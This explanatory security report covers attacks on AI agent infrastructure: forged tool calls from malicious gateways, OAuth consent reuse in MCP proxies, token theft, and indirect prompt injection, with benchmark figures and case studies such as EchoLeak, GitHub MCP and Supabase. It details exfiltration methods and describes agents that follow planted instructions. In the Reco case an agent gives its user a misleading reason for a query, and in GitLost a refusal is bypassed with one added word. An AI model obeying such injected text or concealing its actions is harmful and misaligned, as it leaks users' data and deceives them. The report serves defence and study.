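The user typed "hello". The callback replaced the model's answer with a tool call that would give the researchers control of the developer's machine. Claude Code requested a safety check on the call, but that request also went through the gateway, where the callback rewrote it to make the action look permitted, and Claude Code ran the call. The callback then removed the traces from the next request so the model would not see them.

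The safety check failed because it relied on the connection that the attacker controlled. A more careful model would not have prevented the attack, because the model did not write the tool call. Encryption doesn't protect against this, because the gateway has to decrypt a request to process it.

Checks on the developer's machine can still catch some forged calls, for example by blocking dangerous commands. But they examine only the call that arrives, and Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that no mechanism verifies whether that call matches what the model produced. A forged call that looks like ordinary work, such as reading a file the agent often reads, can therefore pass these checks.

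### Resellers and free routers

Anyone who buys model access from a reseller also sends prompts through a gateway that a stranger runs. The reseller can read the prompts and alter the replies without breaking into anything. Resellers also buy from one another, so several strangers may handle the same prompt. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a possible chain of four services, each of which can read everything. The customer chooses only the first and can't see the rest.

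Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, measured how often these services misbehave. They call them API routers. They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected another 400 free ones from public communities. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) summarises the results:

| What happened | Routers |
| --- | --- |
| The router inserted malicious code into replies | 9 of 428 (1 paid, 8 free) |
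| Decoy AWS credentials in the researchers' requests saw use | 17 |
| Cryptocurrency left the researchers' wallet after they exposed its private key | 1 |

The study used bait to test real services, so its results are stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration. The 2% that inserted code is probably a minimum for this group, since a router could leave replies unaltered during a test and change them only later or only for certain customers. Only one of the nine was a paid router, which is too few to tell whether paying makes a customer safer.

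The figures cover only cheap and free services, not established gateways or a LiteLLM server that a company runs for itself. They matter most to developers who choose a router for its price. A 2% chance of a malicious router may be tolerable for translating a menu, but it is much harder to accept for an agent that can run commands on the developer's computer.

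## Delegated access through OAuth and tool servers

The provider keys on a gateway belong to the organisation that runs it, but agents often need access to a person's or team's account, such as a mailbox or calendar. OAuth lets the account's owner grant an agent limited access and withdraw it without changing the password. An agent that had the password could do anything the owner can until the owner changed it.

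### How a user connects an account

Before the refund assistant could read its first complaint, someone at the shop had to connect the email tool server to the shop's Gmail mailbox. This takes five steps:

1. The shop's manager clicks a button to connect Gmail. The tool server sends the manager's browser to Google's authorisation server, which signs users in and issues tokens. The request includes the tool server's client ID (an identifier it received when its developers registered it with Google), the scopes it wants and a return address.
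2. The manager signs in, and Google shows a consent screen that lists the requested access.
3. When the manager approves, Google sends the browser to the return address with an authorisation code, a short-lived string that represents this one approval.
4. The tool server sends the code directly to Google and receives an access token in exchange, often with a refresh token.
5. The tool server stores the tokens and presents the access token each time it reads or sends email.

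Web addresses are saved in browser histories and server logs, so this method puts only the code in the address and keeps the tokens out of it. The manager's password never reaches the tool server. After the last step, the tool server can use the mailbox without the manager's involvement.

MCP uses much the same sequence between an application and a tool server on the web, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The application sends its first request without a token. The tool server rejects the request and directs the application to an authorisation server, which the application opens in the user's browser. The email tool server may therefore handle two kinds of token, one that it accepts from applications and another that it presents to Gmail.

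### What each check prevents

The authorisation code passes through the user's browser, which gives attackers several chances to steal or redirect it. They may also try to use a token somewhere its issuer never intended. OAuth has a separate check for each of these attacks.

| Check | How it works | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered return address | The authorisation server sends the code only to an address that exactly matches a registered one | An attacker changing the address in a link to receive the code |
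| State value | The program adds a random value to its request and rejects a reply without the same value | An attacker getting someone else's browser to finish a connection that the attacker started |
| PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) | The program commits to a secret in its first request and reveals it when exchanging the code | A thief exchanging a stolen code without the secret |
| Issuer value | The authorisation server identifies itself in its reply, and the program checks that it is the expected one | A malicious authorisation server collecting a code that an honest one issued |
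| Audience field | The token names the server it is for, and other servers reject it | Someone using a token at a different server |

Without the state value, an attacker could start connecting their own Gmail account and get the manager's browser to finish the process. The refund assistant would then work from the attacker's mailbox, where the attacker could read every reply it sent.

PKCE relies on a hash of a secret, a fingerprint from which nobody can practically work out the secret. The tool server sends the hash first and the secret later, and the authorisation server checks that they match. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says an application must refuse to continue if the authorisation server doesn't support PKCE. For most applications, the state value is only a recommendation.

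The audience field depends on three parties. The application has to name the tool server when it requests a token, the authorisation server has to bind the token to that name, and the tool server has to reject tokens meant for other servers. The Model Context Protocol first required applications to name the tool server in June 2025. If the authorisation server doesn't support binding tokens this way, naming the tool server has no effect.

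Scopes limit what a token can do at its intended server. A tool server should specify to the application which scopes a request needs, so that the application doesn't ask for more. If a later task needs another scope, the application asks the user to approve it along with those granted earlier, so that older tasks keep working. An agent's access can therefore grow with each new approval unless someone reduces it.

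### Reusing a user's earlier consent

An MCP application may connect to tool servers its developers don't know about, so they can't register the application in advance with every authorisation server. Dynamic client registration solves this by letting the application register itself and receive a client ID immediately. However, Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* tested 660 authorisation servers and found that only 27 (4%) supported it. Many companies probably avoid it because open registration also helps spammers and phishers.

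Many tool servers act as a proxy between applications and the company whose data they use. The tool server's operator registers it once with that company, and it presents the same client ID for every user and application. It also runs its own authorisation server, where applications can register freely. The company's authorisation server receives only the tool server's client ID, so it can't distinguish between the applications behind it.

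An attacker can exploit this arrangement as follows:

1. A user connects a legitimate application through the tool server and approves the company's consent screen. The company remembers the approval for the tool server's client ID.
2. The attacker registers an application of their own with the tool server, using a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a connection for the new application.
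4. The user clicks the link. The company recognises the client ID and the user's browser, so it skips the consent screen.
5. The tool server sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the tools as that user.

The tool server is a confused deputy because it acts for an attacker using access the user granted. The redirect URI passes its check because the attacker registered it. PKCE doesn't help because the attacker started the connection and knows the code verifier.

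One fix is for the tool server to show its own consent page for each new application, but Obsidian Security found a way around it. The attacker opens the page, approves their own application, and copies the link that leads to the company's authorisation server. A victim who clicks that link never sees the tool server's consent page. To stop this, the tool server has to tie the state value to the browser that gave the approval, usually with a cookie, and reject the reply if a different browser returns it.

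The researchers then got past the cookie check on the tool server of Wix, a website builder, by planting the attacker's cookie in the victim's browser. The attack required control of another site under Wix's domain, which they simulated on their own machine. The test shows that the cookie needed stronger settings, but it does not show that an attacker could have taken over a Wix site.

The tool server of the payments company Square had a consent page but did not stop the copied link. In a demonstration, the researchers used the link to obtain a token that gave access to merchant profiles, transaction history and bank account details. Anyone who had previously authorised the server could have lost control of their account with one click. Square first restricted the return addresses that new applications could register, but applications registered before the change still worked, so an attacker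 who already had one could have continued to use it.

Obsidian Security reported flaws of this kind at several well-known organisations in July and August 2025, and the vendors fixed them in late September. The company demonstrated the flaws against live services and describes no criminal use of them. It doesn't say how many tool servers it tested for the flaw, so the findings show that capable companies made the mistake but not how common it was.

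On 25 November 2025, the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* added explicit rules against the attack. A proxy must record which applications each user has approved and check that record before sending the user on. Its consent page must show the application's name, the access it wants and the address that will receive the code. The proxy may store the state value only after the user approves, and must accept it only once.

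### Passing on a token meant for another service

A tool server could avoid handling two kinds of token by accepting a Gmail token from the application and forwarding it to Gmail. This is called token passthrough, and MCP forbids it.

Suppose the email tool server only lets the refund assistant reply to existing conversations. With token passthrough, the application holds a token that also works directly with Gmail. A thief who copies it can bypass the tool server and send any email the token's scopes allow. If the application sends the same token to a courier's tool server, the courier can also open the shop's mailbox. Gmail's logs may also attribute the tool server's requests to another program, which makes an investigation harder.

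One server in Obsidian Security's study, owned by an unnamed company, combined passthrough with the consent problem. Neither the tool server nor the company's authorisation server prompted the user for consent, so one click on a malicious link gave the attacker a token. The token contained the victim's username and an access key for the company's own API, which the attacker could call directly. The specification already banned passthrough when the researchers found this server, so a clearer rule might not have prevented the failure.

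Under MCP's rules, a tool server must reject any token that was not meant for it. When it calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorisation server. This second rule gives developers a reason to build the proxies that made consent reuse possible. A company can avoid the need for a proxy by adding MCP support to its own product and letting its existing authorisation server issue tokens for the tool server.

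### The July 2026 revision

The latest revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, keeps the rules on audience, passthrough and consent. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it discourages new use of dynamic client registration and recommends client ID metadata documents instead. With these, an application publishes its name and return addresses on a web page and uses that page's address as its client ID. The authorisation server fetches the page, so it can at least link the application to a website.

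The older method remains available for compatibility, and the consent attack still works against badly built proxies that support that method. Obsidian Security found the newer method on only 3 of 78 Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorisation servers. The newer method also exposes the authorisation server to server-side request forgery, because the server must fetch a page for an unknown client. Applications face a similar risk when a malicious tool server gives them the address of its authorisation server. MCP recommends blocking requests to internal addresses.

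The revision also introduced the issuer check, but authorisation servers don't yet have to send the issuer value. Applications must compare the value when they receive one. They continue without the check if the value is missing and the server never announced that it would send one.

Because MCP no longer has sessions, a server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping cart, gives the application an identifier to send back with later calls. The server must not treat the identifier as proof of who is calling, because someone else may guess or copy it. Hyrax (2026) warns that developers who remove session checks without verifying each request will create a security gap.

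Authorisation as a whole is still optional.

### The theft of tokens from Salesloft's Drift

The checks in the OAuth flow don't help much if an attacker steals a valid token from the program that stores it and uses it at the service it was meant for. In August 2025, attackers did this on a large scale with tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot sold by the sales software company Salesloft. Companies had used OAuth to connect Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and to other services. Drift therefore held tokens for many companies' data, as a shared tool server might.

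The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, which cites an investigation by Mandiant. They downloaded code, added a guest user and studied Salesloft's systems. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers entered the GitHub account or the AWS environment.

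Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, including support cases, from 8 to 18 August. They searched it for AWS keys, passwords and credentials for Snowflake, a data storage service. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens. That stopped further exports, but customers still had to find and replace every credential in the stolen data.

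The attack affected up to 700 Salesloft customers, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*. SecurityWeek's *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack* puts the number in the hundreds and lists security companies among them, including BeyondTrust, CyberArk and Rubrik.

The customers' login protections did not help because the attackers never had to log in. A password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone, protect the moment when an employee signs in and approves the connection. That approval produces a token, which Drift was supposed to use without the employee. A thief who presents the same token gets the same access, unless the service ties the token to the program it was issued to.

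The attackers took credentials from the systems around Drift's AI model and did not use prompt injection. The theft would have worked equally well if Drift had been an ordinary contact form.

On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. They could reach only mailboxes connected to Drift, not others at the same company. Salesloft had initially said that customers without the Salesforce connection were unaffected, but Google then advised customers to treat every token that Drift held as compromised.

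### How many tool servers are exposed

An attacker doesn't need to steal a token if a tool server accepts requests without one. The NSA warns that many MCP implementations omit authentication but doesn't say how many, and the available measurements cover slightly different things.

Hyrax cites an Astrix Security survey in which only 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth. The rest were not necessarily open to everyone, since some may have required an API key and others may have run on a user's own computer, where the MCP specification advises against its OAuth process.

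Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* examined the code of more than 19,000 tool server repositories and estimated that between 600 and 1,650 of them (3.1% to 8.6%) contain flaws an attacker could exploit. Of the vulnerable repositories its researchers classified by hand, 42.6% showed signs of AI-generated code. The estimate covers published code and doesn't measure how many machines run it. Many of the repositories may have few users, since Trend Micro itself wondered whether tool servers outnumbered their users.

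Neither study counts the tool servers on the internet that anyone can use without a credential. The most frequently quoted number of exposed servers, 200,000, comes from a dispute about a different weakness.

### The dispute over how MCP starts local servers

When a tool server runs on the same computer as the application, the application starts it with a command from a configuration file and exchanges messages with it through a local channel called STDIO (standard input and output). In April 2026, OX Security argued in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that this way of starting servers is a design flaw in MCP.

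The company objects that Anthropic's official development kits run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start a tool server, the application gets an error, but only after the command has run. This does no harm if the developer wrote the command, but a stranger who can change it can run programs on the machine.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* demonstrates several ways to change an AI application's tool server configuration. LangFlow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, let anyone who could reach its settings page add a local tool server, and the researchers found more than 915 installations on the public internet. Letta AI, a platform for agents, offered only remote tool servers on its web page, but its own servers also accepted local ones if a user altered the request. In the code editor Windsurf, injected text could lead the agent to edit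 the configuration file. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms. They also submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it.

OX Security reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol. It also says Anthropic considers the design a secure default and leaves developers to check what goes into the command. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, "expected" is the only word Anthropic itself has put on the record. In January, nine days after the researchers first contacted it, Anthropic updated its security guidance to advise caution with STDIO.

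There is a good argument for Anthropic's position. The function is meant to start programs, and someone who can edit the configuration on a developer's computer can usually run programs there anyway. A restriction in the development kits could also be easy to bypass. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain commands, but the researchers got around this by using a permitted program that can start others.

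The argument is weaker for web services, where the person who fills in the settings often has no right to run programs on the server. Developers of several products made this mistake independently, which suggests that the risk is easy to miss. OX Security proposed, among other changes, a setting that developers would have to switch on before the kit would run arbitrary commands. This would have warned developers as they were creating the problem, though it would not have made the commands safe, and existing applications would have needed an update.

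Attackers have exploited the same kind of mistake in LiteLLM's function for testing tool servers. The current MCP guidance requires applications that install local servers with one click to show the user the full command and ask for approval. This protects users who read and understand the command, but not a web service that accepts the command from a stranger.

### What the figure of 200,000 counts

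The researchers found about 7,000 servers with STDIO active at public internet addresses. VentureBeat explains that they extrapolated from these to estimate 200,000 vulnerable installations. MCP.Directory's *MCP Security 2026* (2026) interprets the total as including private installations that outside scans couldn't detect. OX Security writes "up to 200,000" but doesn't explain the calculation in its announcement.

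The estimate assumes about 28 unseen installations for each of the 7,000 the researchers found. Those 7,000 have not all been confirmed as compromised or exploitable, because an attacker also needs a way to change the command, which the researchers demonstrated on six live platforms. The word "servers" is also misleading, because several of the affected products, such as LangFlow and Windsurf, are applications that start tool servers.

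Press coverage blurred these distinctions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* kept the words "up to", but its headline used the download count, which is a poor measure of how many people run the software. VentureBeat described the extrapolation correctly near the start of its article but ended by saying the researchers had "documented" 200,000 servers.

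## How injected text becomes a tool call

OAuth can confirm that the email tool server is allowed to use the shop's mailbox, but not that the shop wanted a particular email sent. The model writes the tool call that determines what is sent, and it does so after reading text from strangers.

### One sequence of tokens

The text the application sends to the model includes the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions), the request to handle a new email, the tool descriptions, and the complaint, which arrives as the result of a tool call. The model provider's software turns all of this into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each part begins. The model predicts each next token from everything before it.

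Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a tool result. This usually works, but it is a learned tendency that software doesn't enforce, so the words of an email can still affect which tool call the model writes. Xu and colleagues point out that the model can't reliably tell where text came from or how much authority it should have, so prompt injection may remain a structural weakness. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never fully solve the problem, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

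Database developers had a similar problem and largely solved it. Websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so the database could read the visitor's text as part of the command. Developers can now send the command and the text separately, so the database never runs the text.

A model can't cleanly separate instructions from data, because it has to interpret an email to be useful. If a customer's email asks for a replacement to be sent to a work address, the data contains an instruction that the assistant should probably follow. But if the email asks for a neighbour's order details, the assistant should refuse, because the customer has no right to them. The model can't always work out from the text what a customer has a right to ask for.

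Greshake, Endres and colleagues first described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They showed that an attacker could leave instructions where an application would later find them, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. In one demonstration, Microsoft's Bing Chat read a web page containing text invisible to the user, which changed how the chatbot behaved. They also showed that planted text could control whether and how an application called other APIs.

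Processing untrusted text has been compared to running a stranger's program. In one respect the attacker's job is easier than a programmer's, because the attacker may only have to state a goal and let the model work out the steps.

### From a hostile email to an outgoing message

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle, order 48213, adds a paragraph below the complaint and words it like a note from the shop's staff. In it, the customer asks the assistant to check order 48212 as well and include the delivery details in its reply. The customer doesn't know who placed that order but can guess that it exists because the shop's order numbers run in sequence.

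If the model follows the note, it writes an ordinary order lookup with the other number. Each service then has a good reason to accept the request it receives.

| Request | Credential | Why the receiving service accepts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email tool server fetches the complaint from Gmail | OAuth token | The token is valid and its scope covers reading |
| Application sends the text to the model through the gateway | Gateway key, then provider key | Both keys are valid and within their limits |
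| Application sends the lookup for order 48212 to the order tool server | Bearer token, or none | The tool exists and the argument is an order number |
| Order tool server queries the database | Temporary credentials for its cloud role | The role can read every order |
| Application sends the order record to the model | Gateway key, then provider key | Both keys are valid and within their limits |
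| Email tool server sends the reply through Gmail | OAuth token | The token is valid and its scope covers sending |

The assistant sends the customer an email about a kettle that includes a stranger's name and address. Nobody stole a credential, and every request stayed within the permissions of the program that sent it. The logs may show one more order lookup than usual. Limiting the assistant to replying to the sender wouldn't help, because the sender is the attacker.

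The security company Reco demonstrated something very similar in June 2026 with a Salesforce sales agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable. The researchers planted a fake internal note in a customer record. The agent's system prompt told it to treat such records as data and never follow instructions in them. While preparing a follow-up message, the agent followed the note anyway and queried the database for deals with an unrelated company. It told the user it was checking for an existing deal so that the user wouldn't interfere with one. A single success doesn't show how often the attack works, but it does show that an explicit warning in the system prompt is not a dependable barrier.

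### Other places where instructions can hide

Attackers can also plant instructions in web pages, shared code and images, or in text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a prompt. Greshake and colleagues describe a two-stage attack in which a short instruction makes the model fetch a longer one. An agent with long-term memory may store an injected instruction and read it again during a later task. The refund assistant could then mishandle one customer's complaint because of an email that another customer sent a month earlier.

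Tool descriptions are a less obvious place for injected text. Each tool server supplies its own descriptions, so a hostile server can put instructions for the model in them, an attack that security researchers call tool poisoning. Descope, a company that sells login and access software, explains that the description enters the model's context as soon as the client lists the tools. A poisoned tool can therefore influence the model even if the agent never calls it.

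The instructions can also be about another server's tools. Suppose the shop adds a tool server for tracking parcels, which has no access to the mailbox. Its description includes an instruction to send a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The model reads this alongside the email tool's description and may add the extra recipient to its next call to that tool. The email tool server then sends the copy with its own OAuth token. Descope calls this cross-server shadowing. OAuth's audience field stops someone from using a token at the wrong server, but it doesn't help here because the token never leaves the email tool server.

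Reviewing tool descriptions before installation helps only until they change. A server can return a harmless description while someone is evaluating it and a malicious one a week later, which is known as a rug pull. The tool's developer may have turned malicious, or an attacker may have broken into the developer's systems. According to Descope, MCP clients did not alert users when a description changed between sessions.

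A malicious tool server can do harm without misleading the model. In 2025 Koi Security found one, the postmark-mcp package, which posed as a tool server for the email delivery service Postmark. Descope reports that a single changed line added the attacker as a hidden recipient of every email sent with the tool. Even if the model wrote a correct call, with the right recipient and text, the server's code would still copy in the attacker, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have protected anyone who installed the package. Descope doesn't say how many emails the attacker received.

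### How often attacks succeed

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a public competition with British and American government institutes and several model developers. Participants had to hijack an agent through text it read during a task and hide the hijacking from the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) published the results in March. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and every model failed at least once.

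That is about 21,000 attempts per model. A model that resisted 9,999 of every 10,000 attacks would still probably have failed about twice, so the result shows that no model was immune, but it doesn't show that all were equally weak.

Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark, a fixed set of attacks from its competitions that it replays against newer models. The 2026 version that Anthropic uses has 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1, reports results from this benchmark and from tests with other attackers. The figures below are for the model without Anthropic's probes, which check tool results for injected instructions.

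| Test | Who attacked | Tries per scenario | What counted as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Competition participants, whose attacks Gray Swan replayed | 1 to 15 | An irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data | 0.1% after 1 try, 1.0% after 15 |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade | 200 | The agent followed the injected instruction | 9.26% of tries; 31 scenarios |
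| Coding, same scenarios | A stronger version of Shade | 200 | The agent followed the injected instruction | 56.87% of tries; 38 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | Shade | 200 | The agent followed the injected instruction | 0.07% of tries; 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Professional testers, with attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | A program confirmed that the injection had worked | 2.64% of tries; 10 scenarios |

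The gap between 0.1% and 57% is partly due to differences between the attackers. Competition participants wrote the benchmark's attacks for other models, while Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it used for the test.

Another reason is that Fable 5.1 didn't answer all the requests. When Anthropic's filter against hacking misuse blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Every success by the stronger coding attacker came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. This reflects well on Fable 5.1, but it wouldn't help a customer whose request went to Opus 4.8.

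Anthropic considers the coding tests deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target works, and each failed try increases the chance of detection. This argument applies to the refund assistant, which outsiders can't inspect. It is weaker for a widely sold product, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own account.

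The benchmark scenarios closest to the refund assistant are those in which the agent calls tools. Fable 5.1's failure rate in those scenarios was 0.0% after 15 tries, and most successful attacks were against agents operating a screen. But Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still fall to new ones. Claude Opus 5's failure rate after 15 tries rose from 2.0% in July, according to The Decoder, to 4.8% in September, after the benchmark had gained 670 attacks and nine scenarios. Anthropic also changed how it ran the test, but the new attacks probably account for much of the increase.

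Other developers publish less. VentureBeat's spring 2026 comparison found that OpenAI reported a single score for known attacks on GPT-5.5's connections to outside services, and Google reported no injection results for Gemini 3. Both companies have since released newer models. In September's Gray Swan results, the best model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which failed 9.2% of the time after 15 tries. Most others failed 24% to 53% of the time. Some of those models may have had extra safeguards, since Gray Swan tests them through their public APIs.

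These figures will date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate per try can still add up. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

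1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an assistant resists 99% of attacks, an attacker who sends a hundred malicious emails has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Sending that many emails costs almost nothing.

Readers can check the formula against results for several Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5 against very strong attacks. VentureBeat reports February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, without safeguards.

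| Model | Success after one try | Number of tries | Measured success | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 (Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026) | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | More than 99.9% |

The formula is roughly right for a few tries but much too high for many tries, probably mainly because some tasks are far easier to attack than others. Suppose each try succeeds 2% of the time against half of an attacker's targets and never against the other half. The average success rate is 1% per try, but after 100 tries on each target, the attacker will have succeeded against only about 43% of them, compared with the 63% given by the formula.

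Anthropic's tests show this kind of clustering. When Opus 5 operated a computer, Shade succeeded in five of 2,800 tries, all in the same scenario. If each try had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the five successes would have been spread across about four of the 14 scenarios. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 tries in a coding test, according to VentureBeat, so its 78.6% failure rate on screen tasks is a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere.

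A formula based on the attacker's first try gives too low an estimate if the attacker learns between tries. An attacker who reads the assistant's replies can improve the next email, so the tenth try may have a much better chance than the first. Gray Swan's stronger version of Shade, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, had a success rate six times as high as the weaker version's against the same 40 coding scenarios. Detection can stop the attempts early, but only if someone is watching for failed ones.

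The formula also fits poorly when one attacker has many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. These attempts aren't independent, because the text is the same and many of the agents may be too. The email might fail everywhere or work on most of the agents. An attacker can also test emails on their own copy of the product and send one only after it works there, so a victim may see only one attempt.

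Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant failed. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate per attempt was probably below 0.05%. But that limit applies only to attackers like those who took part, and a more skilled one might still succeed. Willison thinks that developers' training of their models has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

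## Case studies of prompt injection and tool abuse

Benchmarks measure how often a model follows injected text, but what an attacker gains depends on what the agent can read and where it can send data. Researchers demonstrated the first four cases below. In the fifth, a cloud provider sent instructions to its customers' agents.

### EchoLeak: an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the emails and files that the employee can open and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. In January 2025, Aim Security found that an outsider could use this search to access a company's internal data, and named the attack EchoLeak.

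An outsider with no access to Copilot can still send an employee an email. The email stays in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question and the search picks it up along with internal documents. Copilot reads all of this with the employee's permissions, and the email's text leads it to put the most sensitive details it has found into its answer.

Copilot couldn't send emails. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attack instead used an image to get the data out. When an answer contains an image, the application that displays the answer fetches the image from a web address. If Copilot writes the stolen text into that address, the request delivers the text to whoever runs the server. Aim Security got past all three Microsoft safeguards that should have interfered with this.

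| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier for injected instructions | Block emails that give Copilot orders | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Filter on Copilot's answers | Remove links to outside sites | It missed a less common way of writing a link |
| List of approved sites for images | Stop the application from contacting unknown servers | A Microsoft Teams preview service on the list would fetch any address it received |

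The Teams service was a second confused deputy, since it contacted the attacker's server on behalf of an application that wasn't allowed to. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Reports call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open a link or an attachment, but they still have to ask Copilot something that brings the email into the prompt.

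Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips images and the less common kind of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work, which makes Copilot safer but gives it less information. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

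Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. This is accurate in that the exploit targeted a real product, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

Other researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can search the web and a connected Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so the user's employer might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August 2025, about two months after the researchers reported it.

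### The GitHub tool server: from a public issue to private repositories

GitHub's official tool server lets an agent read and change data in a user's GitHub account. A developer might connect it to a chat application such as Claude Desktop and ask for an overview of a project's issues (bug reports and requests). Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue on a public repository.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration from May of that year. The company, which sells security software for agents, set up an account with a public repository for a simple Pac-Man game and several private repositories. It filed a malicious issue in the public repository. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, quotes part of the issue in his post on *GitHub MCP Exploited*. In the issue, Invariant Labs praised the project, regretted that its author wasn't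 better known, and asked for a new chapter based on all the author's repositories.

The researchers asked Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, to look at the game's open issues. The agent found the malicious issue and read the user's private repositories, which it could access because the tool server's credential covered the whole account. It then opened a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request named the user's private projects and revealed the user's salary and planned move to South America.

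Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking individual calls. A user who still read each request could have noticed that the agent had turned to private files after a question about a Pac-Man game.

The tool server worked as designed and every request was valid, so Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't solve the problem with a patch to the server. That August, GitHub (2025) added a check that scans tool calls involving public repositories for credentials. The check should stop an agent from pasting a recognisable API key into a public issue. It probably wouldn't have stopped this demonstration, because a salary or a travel plan doesn't have the format of a key.

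Nobody was harmed, as the researchers used repositories they had made for the purpose. But *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) reports that the weakness came back a year later in GitHub's own Agentic Workflows. Noma Security disclosed the flaw, which it called GitLost, in July 2026. An issue on a public repository could again lead an agent to reveal private code, because the vulnerable workflow could read every repository in the organisation. The agent refused at first, but adding the word "Additionally" to the injected request changed its answer.

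### The Supabase tool server: a support ticket with an administrator's reach

Supabase provides databases for applications, and its tool server lets a coding agent query and change them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises a scenario that researchers at General Analysis constructed in the summer of 2025. In it, a developer uses the server with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and asks the agent to list the latest support tickets. One of the tickets contains instructions for the agent.

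The database in the scenario had sensible permissions for people. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* explains that customers could only create tickets and messages, while support staff could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. These limits relied on row-level security, database rules that determine which records each user can see. But the agent connected with a credential called service_role, which ignores those rules by design.

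The customer's text passed from the identity with the fewest permissions to the one with the most. A support worker who followed the instructions in it would have got an error message, but the agent could read the private tables and wrote their contents into the ticket, where the customer could see them.

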